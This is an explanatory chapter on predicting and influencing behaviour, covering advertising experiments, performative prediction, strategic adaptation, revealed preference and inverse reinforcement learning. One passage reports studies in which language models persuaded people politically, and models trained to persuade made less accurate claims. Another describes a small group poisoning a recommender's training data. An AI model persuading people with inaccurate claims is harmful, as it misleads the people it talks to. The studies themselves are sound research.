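Trying the action on a random group avoids many of these problems, but effects are harder to measure than risks. With 1,000 customers like A, the company's estimate of their 60% risk would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. If it gave a random half of them a discount, its estimate of the discount's effect would typically be off by about three points, which is more than the effect itself.

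Advertising is an extreme example of how an intervention can work yet explain almost none of the variation in people's behaviour. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao's *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015) analyses 25 large online experiments, most of which reached millions of people. In one example, a campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the shop keeps half of its sales as profit. Sales have to rise by 28 cents per person for the campaign to break even, and by 35 cents for a return of 25%. But spending averages $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. Even when the campaign earns a 25% return, knowing who saw the advertisements therefore explains only about 0.0005% of the variation in spending (an R-squared of 0.000005).

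The shop would need about 720,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 35 cents, and about 18 million to tell a 25% return from breaking even. In the 25 experiments, the confidence interval for the return was typically more than 100 percentage points wide.

Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't fails to isolate the advertisement's effect, because advertisers target likely buyers. If those people would have spent just 5% more than others anyway, that difference would be as large as the effect of the successful campaign.

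### Effects that are hard to foresee

In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested whether experts could predict which programmes would work best at getting people to exercise more. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes and tried them on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave members a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

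Professors of public health, professionals in applied behavioural science and members of the public had tried to forecast the results. Their forecasts were far too optimistic and had almost no correlation with the measured effects. As in other megastudies, many of the programmes had similar effects and were hard to rank, especially with an average of only about 1,100 members in each. But a gym choosing a programme on expert advice would have faced the same difficulty. It could easily have predicted from past visits who would come next week, and still not have known how to get the others to come.

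Experiments on persuasion test more directly whether information about a person helps to change their mind. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to a reader's characteristics did not make them significantly more persuasive.

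Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a larger benefit in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the opponent's odds of moving towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than the humans. The 81% estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%.

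In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Conversations with the best models shifted people's views by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Personalising the arguments added less than one point. Training the models to persuade and telling them to fill their arguments with facts and evidence helped considerably more, but also made their claims less accurate.

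These models are now old, and all three studies measured what people said they believed, mostly straight after reading or talking. The models also had little information about each person compared with a personal agent that can read its user's email. More detail might help more, but in these experiments an argument that worked well on one person usually worked about as well on others.

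## How people's responses to a prediction can change its accuracy

A prediction can change behaviour. If someone tells a stubborn man that he is about to turn his head left, he can turn it right instead. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) used this example in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, where he argued that some choices are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret.

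### Someone who wants to defy the prediction

Secrecy seems to protect a prediction, because people can't defy what they don't know. But a person may be able to work out what the prediction must be. Scriven's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is choosing between two or more options and could take any of them.
2. He wants to prove the prediction wrong, and cares about this more than about which option he gets.
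3. He knows all the information that the predictor has, and he has the time and ability to work out what it implies before he chooses.
4. If the information implied that he would choose option A, he would work this out and choose something else.
5. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

The predictor gains nothing by expecting defiance and predicting the opposite, because the person can work that out too. The predictor might still guess correctly, but would have no grounds for confidence in the guess. Scriven thought this could be true even if exact laws governed everything people do. People could then use the laws to explain the choice afterwards, but not to predict it. He added that a programmer could easily make a computer behave the same way.

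Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person defying the prediction can both have enough time and computing power at once. The predictor's failure shows that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor had enough to finish its calculation, and the person needs enough to duplicate that calculation. But each side has to take account of what the other is calculating, so the more one side does, the more the other may have to do.

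Suppose a predictor and a defier, who is trying to make the prediction false, each need an hour more than the other has. If the predictor has ten hours and the defier has five, the predictor finishes, the defier doesn't, and the prediction comes true. If the times are swapped, the predictor has to guess. They can't both finish, whatever times they have. The predictor fails in the second case only for lack of time, so the choice may still have been predictable in principle.

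Scriven could instead give the defier unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever stop calculating, which they say is impossible even in principle. Their reply leaves Scriven's conclusion unproved, but they accept the weaker claim that for any given predictor, there could be someone it can't predict. They see no reason to believe in a person no possible predictor could predict.

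Few people using a feed are in the position Scriven describes. Nina, the viewer choosing between baking and celebrities, doesn't know what the company has recorded about her and can't run its model. She also cares more about finding a good video than about surprising the company. If she did want to be unpredictable, she could choose by tossing a coin, as a player facing Shannon's machine could.

### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

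Public forecasts usually reach many people, and most of them respond little or not at all. But the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for this response and still be accurate. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts in the same year.

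Suppose a candidate would win 57% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when her victory looks safe. Once a pollster publishes a forecast, her result in per cent is

vote share = 66 − 0.2 × forecast

If the pollster publishes a forecast of 57%, the candidate gets 54.6%, whereas a forecast of 55% leads to a result of exactly 55%. A forecast that matches the outcome it produces is called a fixed point. In symbols, f = R(f), where R(f) is the outcome that follows forecast f.

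A simple graph shows why there is often such a point. It is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the actual vote share up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the forecasts that come true. A second line shows the result that each forecast would produce. It starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If this line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once.

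Even if people react to a published election forecast, some forecast would still come true if the result varied continuously with the forecast. This means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Scriven pointed out that elections may break this condition at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate gets 52% of the vote after any forecast of 50% or less, but only 48% after any forecast that she will win, because some of her supporters stay at home. No forecast can then come true, because forecasting a win makes her lose and forecasting 50% or less makes her win. If fewer supporters stayed at home and she still got 51% after being forecast to win, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

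If a small change in a forecast can make the chance of an event jump, there may be no single accurate forecast. Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can solve this problem by randomising. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so every forecast is wrong. But if the forecaster announces 50% half the time and very slightly more than 50% the other half, the errors cancel and the forecasts are almost exactly right on average. Perdomo proves that learning algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently however people respond, provided that the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the features used to predict them.

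However, being right on average may be of little use. These forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest of any forecast in the example. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. The forecaster is therefore most accurate when announcing 0%, which makes the event almost certain not to happen, or 100%, which makes it almost certain to happen.

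Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people would respond to every possible forecast, including how far they would believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

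There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, such as customers in a bank run. If customers withdraw their money only when they expect others to, "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" can each come true. A forecaster who aims only to be accurate then has no reason to publish one rather than the other.

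### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A learning system can look for a fixed point by trial and error, without knowing the response function. It makes predictions, records what happens and retrains. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues developed a theory of this process, which they called performative prediction. It covers any setting where using a prediction changes the behaviour being predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which the system fits a model to the data, and the data change once the model is in use.

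Suppose a feed predicts how many minutes its viewers will spend on cooking videos each evening, and shows more of these videos when the prediction is higher. The average result is

minutes watched = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

If the first forecast is 10 minutes, viewers watch for 15. The company retrains the model, which now predicts 15, and viewers watch for 17.5. The next forecasts are 17.5, 18.75 and 19.4. Each forecast is half as far from 20 minutes as the one before, and a forecast of 20 would match the result.

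If the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts keep growing, from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and each increase is 1.2 times the one before. No possible viewing time is a fixed point, because 10 + 1.2f equals f only when f is −50. Real viewers have limited time, so their response would have to weaken at some point, and retraining might then settle at a much higher figure.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the general condition under which repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle:

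ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift per unit of change in the model. The number γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly a change in the data can alter the correction that training makes. In words, people's response to a change in the model must be weak compared with how strongly the data determine a single best fit. With squared error, as in the cooking example, γ and β are equal, so the sensitivity must be below 1.

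When the condition holds, the distance from the stable model after k rounds is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. If εβ/γ is 0.5, five rounds reduce a gap of 10 minutes to at most about 0.3 minutes.

Thresholds can break the continuity condition. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, a tiny change in a prediction near 60% can make a large difference to a student. Perdomo's randomised forecasts still work in such cases because they don't require continuity.

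### Stable models and the best model

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. This doesn't make it the best model, because another one might do better on the different data that it would produce. If D(θ) stands for the data that follow from using model θ, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D, then

- a stable model θₛ has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₛ)), and
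- the best model has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Suppose viewing times become more varied as the feed shows more cooking videos, so that their variance is twice the forecast. A forecast of 20 minutes is right on average and has an average squared error of 40. A forecast of 16 minutes leads to an average of 18, so it is two minutes too low, but the variance falls to 32 and the average squared error is 32 + 2² = 36. The lower forecast is more accurate overall because it makes viewers easier to predict.

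Ordinary retraining would not find this improvement. On data collected while the forecast was 20, a forecast of 16 has an error of 40 + 4² = 56, so it looks much worse than 20, which has an error of 40. The company would see the improvement only after using the lower forecast, and the next round of retraining would then raise the forecast to 18. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting current behaviour better) from steering (moving behaviour to where the error is smaller). The forum post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* applies this idea to AI forecasters, arguing that training leads to fixed points rather than steering if it treats the outcome as given when it adjusts the forecast.

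Accuracy may also be the wrong aim. If a model predicts that a student will leave school and her teachers then persuade her to stay, the prediction was wrong but useful. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a paradoxical notion in such cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence what happens. The mathematics can accommodate either aim, because the "error" being minimised can penalise bad outcomes as well as bad forecasts.

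### People who adapt to the rule

So far people have responded to a forecast of the outcome. They may also change the features that a model uses, in order to get a better decision. Researchers call the study of this behaviour strategic classification. In the usual model, a person compares the benefit of a better decision with the cost of changing what the system observes:

chosen features = those with the largest (benefit of the decision − cost of the change)

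Suppose a lender gives loans to people who make at least 20 phone calls a week, because such people have usually repaid. A loan is worth £10 to each applicant, and each extra call costs £1. People who normally make between 11 and 19 calls will now make enough to qualify, although they are no more likely to repay than before.

The lender could raise the requirement to 29 calls. Then only people who normally make 20 or more will find it worthwhile to qualify, so the rule again selects the people it was meant to. But many of them now have to make up to nine pointless calls a week. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that rules designed for perfectly rational applicants can impose especially large burdens of this kind. Real applicants also differ in what they know and how much they care, so their behaviour changes less abruptly than the model assumes.

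Some adaptation is useful. If students study harder because a university uses an exam to choose applicants, they may learn something. But if people make extra phone calls because a lender uses call records to decide who gets a loan, they don't become any better at repaying it.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, which tested a way to make predictions that account for how people adapt to them. The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them rewards based on the records. The app imitated lending apps that use such data to decide who gets credit.

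The researchers first offered people money to change particular habits, for example by making more calls in a week, to find out how hard each change was. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. People also found it harder to change complicated measures, such as how much their call lengths varied, than simple ones, such as the average length.

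In the next stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. Telling some of them how the app made its guess reduced the predictive performance of standard models by an average of 23%. It reduced the performance of models that accounted for how hard each habit was to change by only about 8%.

These models give less weight to habits that people can easily change. They fit the original data less well, but they predict better once people change their behaviour in response. Some people can send extra texts more easily than others, so a high score may mean either that someone has a high income or that they find it easy to send texts. If it were equally easy for everyone, the extra texts might hardly matter, because everyone would send about the same number and a lender could subtract them.

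The experiment is good evidence that people will adapt when they know the rule and can gain from it. It doesn't show how much real borrowers adapt, since the participants were explicitly invited to do so and played for small rewards instead of loans. But Björkegren and colleagues also cite evidence from outside experiments. After local officials in Colombia learned how a welfare programme decided who was eligible, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In another study, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer.

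Companies often keep their rules secret and retrain regularly. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining could converge slowly or not at all, because people adapted to each new rule. Their method did better, but it requires an estimate of how hard it is for people to change each behaviour, and few companies have run the experiments needed to produce one.

A group acting together can influence a model in ways that one person can't. Suppose 1% of the musicians on a streaming service add the same inaudible signal to their songs and get the service's training data to label these songs as worth promoting. If only one in 10,000 other songs contains the signal, a theorem that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present implies that the trained model will promote at least

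1 − (0.99 / 0.01) × 0.0001 ≈ 99%

of songs to which someone adds the signal. The result assumes that the service fits its data perfectly and doesn't notice the trick. But it shows that a small group can have a large influence if its signal is rare enough.

### How far rankings steer clicks

When a feed predicts which video Nina is most likely to click and puts it at the top, she is more likely to see it, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

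*Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search advertising to show how much an advertisement's position can affect clicks. Moving an advertisement from second place to first added 4.8 clicks per thousand showings to an average of 23.3, an increase of 21%. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that one of two equally appealing advertisements will get more clicks, and always puts it first. That advertisement will get about 28 clicks per thousand showings, and the other will get about 23. If the model doesn't account for position, these results will make its prediction seem correct.

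*Managing Congestion in Two-Sided Platforms* (2023) found that people using a room-rental website were more likely to click on rooms near the top of the list. Once they had clicked, a room's position made no difference to whether they asked to rent it. Rooms near the top still get more requests overall because more people look at them, but a click on one of these rooms is weaker evidence that someone likes it.

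The effect can be much larger in general web search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment in which a browser extension rearranged people's search results. Consistently moving the first result down the page could distort its traffic by as much as 66%. They use this figure to estimate how much of a website's search traffic Google could influence. They assume that 80% of the traffic comes from Google, that the site is in one of the top two places for 70% of those visits, and that the effect is a fifth smaller in second place. Using the smaller effect throughout gives

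0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%

The 66% comes from an experiment, but the other numbers are partly assumptions, so the result is an illustration and not a measurement of any particular site.

### How large the effects are elsewhere

Predictions do not always influence their environment when they concern people, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* states that they do. The predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, had no effect on the teenagers' grades, because researchers were predicting outcomes that had already happened.

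Even predictions that people use may have little effect. For example, schools in Wisconsin saw scores for their students' risk of dropping out, but the scores may have had no effect on graduation rates.

After seeing an election forecast, some voters may move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect), while others may move towards the one that is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong each effect is. If the two effects are equally strong, a forecast could change many people's votes and still be correct.

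A prediction's effect on behaviour depends partly on how many people rely on it. A navigation service used by most drivers in a city can fill an empty road by recommending it, but one with a few hundred users can't. Competition can reduce this influence. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, two firms offering identical services have no power to steer their users, because anyone can switch freely. Competition does less to limit the influence of a feed that has learned someone's tastes over several years, because the feed is harder to replace.

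As with the phone company's discounts, a prediction's effect is hard to measure if similar people always get the same prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a severity score that influences how doctors treat a patient, and so whether the patient survives. Slightly randomising the scores would help separate their effect from that of the symptoms, though there are much stronger reasons not to do this in a hospital than in a video feed.

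Most of the theory also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, whatever came before it. This is reasonable for a driver choosing a road, but less so for someone whose tastes change after years of using a feed.

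## What choices reveal about preferences

Economists have argued for decades about when choices show what a person wants, and the same question arises when a company predicts Nina's clicks well. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without asking them anything or guessing at their states of mind. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what someone chose out of the options they had.

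### A test for contradictions

It takes at least two purchases to conflict with this theory. Suppose coffee costs £1 and cake £2 on Monday. Tom buys one coffee and two cakes for £5, although two coffees and one cake would have cost £4. On Tuesday the café swaps the prices. Tom buys two coffees and one cake for £5, although one coffee and two cakes would have cost £4.

On Monday Tom paid an extra pound for a basket with more cake than coffee, and on Tuesday he paid an extra pound for one with more coffee than cake. If Tom would rather keep his money than waste it, no fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases. Contradictions can also come from a longer loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

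In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's purchases contain no such contradictions, a utility function can explain all of them. The function gives every basket of goods a score, with higher scores for baskets that contain more, and the person always bought the highest-scoring basket they could afford. The score only summarises the choices, so it doesn't have to correspond to any feeling.

Afriat also devised an index of how serious a person's contradictions are. It is the largest number e, between 0 and 1, for which the contradictions disappear when a rejected basket counts as affordable only if

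cost of the rejected basket ≤ e × amount spent

Each day Tom spent £5 and rejected a basket that cost £4, so his efficiency index is 4/5, or 0.8. At that value, each rejected basket only just counts as affordable, and Tom could be indifferent between the two. An index of 1 nearly always means perfect consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out an exception. If a contradiction depends on two baskets costing exactly the same, it disappears as soon as e falls below 1, so the index is still 1.

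### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account, at an exchange rate that changed each round. Only one account paid out, with equal odds for each, and the points in the other were worth nothing.

The average index was 0.881. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659, and every one of them made contradictory choices, so the real participants were not choosing at random. But only 22.8% of the real participants were perfectly consistent, and only 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for treating someone as consistent. Younger people and those with more education or higher incomes tended to score higher. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, even when compared with people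 of similar income and education. The index may therefore reflect a skill that matters outside the experiment, although this doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

People can also choose consistently but badly. A participant who put every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, would have had a perfect index. But whenever the rate favoured red, they could have got more points, with the same chance of a payout, by choosing the red account. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and the average index fell to 0.733.

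Passing the test means less when there are many goods. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example with two sets of prices, where 82% of possible combinations of choices are consistent with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Shoppers can contradict themselves only if they concentrate their spending on particular goods, and most ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread it thinly. Someone who filled a supermarket trolley at random could therefore easily look rational. Viewing records are even harder to test, since videos have no prices and viewers rarely face the same options twice.

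### Treating inconsistency as noise

Samuelson's theory has no place for someone who chooses differently on two identical occasions. Random utility models allow for this by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the option they value most. Each option has a settled value v, and a random amount ε is added to it on each occasion:

value of option a at the moment of choice = v(a) + ε(a)

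The person takes the option with the highest total. If ε follows a particular bell-like distribution, the chance of choosing a is

P(a) = e^(v(a)/σ) / sum of e^(v(b)/σ) over all the options b

where σ measures the amount of noise. With two options, this is the same formula that click models use to turn a sum of weights into a probability. If Nina picks the bread lesson over the celebrity quarrel three times out of four, the lesson's settled value is higher by σ × ln 3, or about 1.1σ.

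Her choices therefore show only how large the difference in value is relative to the noise. If she cared twice as much about baking and the noise were also twice as large, her record would look the same.

Her choices also don't reveal what the noise is. In their survey of methods for inferring preferences, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that economists usually treat ε as part of what the person wants at that moment, which she knows and the observer doesn't. On this view, Nina really did want gossip on one evening in four. AI researchers often use the same formula to describe "noisy rationality", in which people sometimes take a worse option by mistake. Designing a feed to help Nina would require knowing which view is true of her, but both give exactly the same prediction.

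### Decoys and framing

Some inconsistent choices follow a pattern that random utility models can't explain. In any such model, adding an option can't make an existing one more popular. If someone would choose a bread lesson from three videos, it must have the highest total value of the three, so she would also have chosen it from any two that included it.

In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people can become more likely to choose an option when a decoy is added, which is another option that is clearly worse than that one but not worse than all the others. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely describes offering 100 students a web subscription to *The Economist* for $59 or a print and web subscription for $125, and 32% chose both print and web. When he offered another group a third option, print alone for $125, nobody took it, but 84% chose both.

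The students were not spending their own money, and decoys don't always work. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the decoy effect was common when numbers described the products, but mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or tried them. Decoys may therefore influence choices between subscription prices more than choices between videos.

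Framing effects, in which the way options are described changes what people choose, are a more general problem. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it to the same gamble.

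Random errors would not move so many people in the same direction. A modeller can fit the results by giving each description its own set of values, which may predict choices very well. But the model then contains two conflicting preferences about the same deaths, with nothing to show which, if either, is what people really want.

### Beliefs, preferences and mistakes

Even a perfectly consistent choice can have several explanations. Suppose that Sam pays £30 to insure his phone for a year. If he is deciding purely on the average cost, then

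£30 ≤ chance he gives to breaking it × his loss if it breaks

Suppose Sam pays £30 to insure his phone against breakage. If he thinks the chance of it breaking is 10%, losing the phone must matter to him at least as much as losing £300. If he thinks the chance is 30%, the loss need only be worth £100 to him. Or he may not have wanted insurance, and failed to notice that the shop had already ticked the box. The purchase is the same in every case, so it doesn't show whether Sam needs better information about breakages, an unticked box or no help.

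Observing more choices can narrow down the explanations. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from a series of actions. The reward function gives each situation and action a score, which the person seems to be trying to maximise. In the largest published application, described by Rawat and Rust, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh time against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

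Economists use similar methods to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried, assuming that preferences stay the same when prices and taxes change. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there is little evidence of what Danes do when the tax is low. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated other tax policies. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol made most citizens better off, increased revenue and cut emissions.

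But these methods need an assumed model of how people decide, and even with the right model, different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard proof. Suppose a woman values a reward or penalty 10% less for each step before it arrives. Suppose we then add to her goals 900 points for entering a café, a penalty of 100 points for each further step she stays, and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving. If she leaves after one step, the leaving penalty is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 points when she enters, so it cancels the bonus. The sums also cancel if she stays longer. She would therefore behave the same way with or without these additions, so no record of her behaviour can rule them out.

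### A perfect prediction that fits opposite goals

The ambiguity in the café example does no harm as long as the model of her decisions is right, because both sets of goals rank her possible plans in the same order. The problem is much worse if the observer doesn't know how well people pursue their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who can predict what a person would do in any situation, and ask whether that observer could work out what the person wants.

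Any behaviour is the product of a goal and a decision procedure, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. If R is the goal and p the planner, the behaviour is p(R). For Nina, who usually clicks on baking videos, all these combinations fit:

| What Nina wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To watch baking videos | She usually picks what she wants most |
| To avoid baking videos | She usually picks what she wants least |
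| Nothing in particular | She follows fixed habits |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She never makes a mistake |

Any goal fits Nina's behaviour if her planner is assumed to produce that behaviour whatever her goal is. A system that tried to help her without assuming anything about her planner could go badly wrong, because whatever it did, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some possible goal.

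Armstrong and Mindermann show why choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and a planner. To turn the sensible explanation of Nina's behaviour into its opposite, a programmer only has to reverse the goal and have the planner reverse it back. This takes a few extra characters, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

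The explanations in the last two rows may be even simpler. Any combination that generates Nina's behaviour must contain at least as much information as the behaviour itself, and these two contain hardly anything more. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, experiments have found that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can change how much they will pay for goods, and that the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. An account of people's real preferences would have to separate them from all such influences.

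Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is very short. But the result about opposite goals is convincing, and it differs from ordinary doubts about evidence. Forecasters can usually compare two theories of the weather by waiting for a day on which their predictions differ, but Nina's goal and its opposite, each with its own planner, predict the same actions for her whole life, so watching her for longer can't show which is right.

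### What else could settle it

People routinely work out what their friends want, and often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or an obvious mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because behaviour alone can't establish them.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. An observer can rule out the idea that Nina hates baking by assuming only that people choose what they want more often than what they don't when the options are few and familiar. But the observer can't infer much from that assumption about what she wants late at night, in an endless feed. An observer who assumes that people choose best when they are rested will trust her morning choices more, and may reach a different conclusion from one who trusts every click equally.

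Another approach is to ask Nina what she likes. A survey answer is also behaviour, so it could come from someone who always says the opposite of what she means. But assuming that people usually try to answer honestly is about as safe as assuming that they usually choose what they want. The greater difficulty is that answers vary too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Choices and answers tend to go wrong for different reasons, though, so if Nina clicks on baking videos at every hour and also says that she likes them, the two together are better evidence than either alone.

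Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice stays in the game instead of folding. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Evidence about how she decides might show which is true, but more records of her behaviour wouldn't, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows all of it.

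If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stayed in when her chances were good or when they were bad. This would separate two explanations that fit the same action. But the reader would have to know what each part of the code represented, which is much harder to establish for the parts of a human brain. Brain scans and response times could add useful evidence, but interpreting them would still require assumptions.

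### How much a wrong model matters

Since no model of human decisions will be perfect, it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong goal or a completely wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are fairly optimistic. They prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred goal, but their proof needs a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that the observer recorded. Under conditions that rule out such cases,

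average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

where c measures how sharply the choices distinguish one goal from another. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the goal.

The researchers also tested this on a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. An algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how ten people flew. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed skilful flying would put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers made the algorithm's model of the pilot more like the real players, its estimate became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

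Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They measure the error on a scale where 0 means two goals produce the same ranking of plans and 1 means they produce opposite rankings. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about how their actions affect the world, the error can be about 0.5 or more. However, being wrong about the amount of noise does no harm in the standard noisy models.

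The café example shows how a small mistake can have such a large effect. The bonus of 900 points and the penalty of 1,000 cancel for someone who gives the next step 90% of the weight of the current one. If the true figure is 91%, the penalty is worth 910 points and each visit loses her ten points. An observer who assumed 90% would have had no reason to reject a goal that included the bonus and penalty. But if the real differences between her options are only a point or two, a system that pursued this goal for her would keep her out of cafés almost regardless of what she missed.

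These results are compatible. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case among all possible goals, including very strange ones, whereas the algorithm in the landing game only had to find one number. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single goal fits the data best, which is rarely true. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible goals in advance could prevent many of the worst errors. However, the restricted set has to include the right goal, which is much harder to ensure for what someone wants from life than for the position of a landing pad.

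Some wrong assumptions about how people choose are especially harmful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that models in which people always choose perfectly are not robust to any error, while models with noise are robust to several kinds. But adding noise is a poor substitute for knowing what kind of mistakes people make. In simulations described in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that people were noisily rational when they were irrational in some other way harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. An observer who thinks she saw both will conclude that she values them about equally.

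An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because she was effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, this kind of error leads the robot towards the opposite of the person's real goal. A personal agent that learned to buy groceries from old receipts could easily make this mistake, since receipts don't show which products were out of stock.

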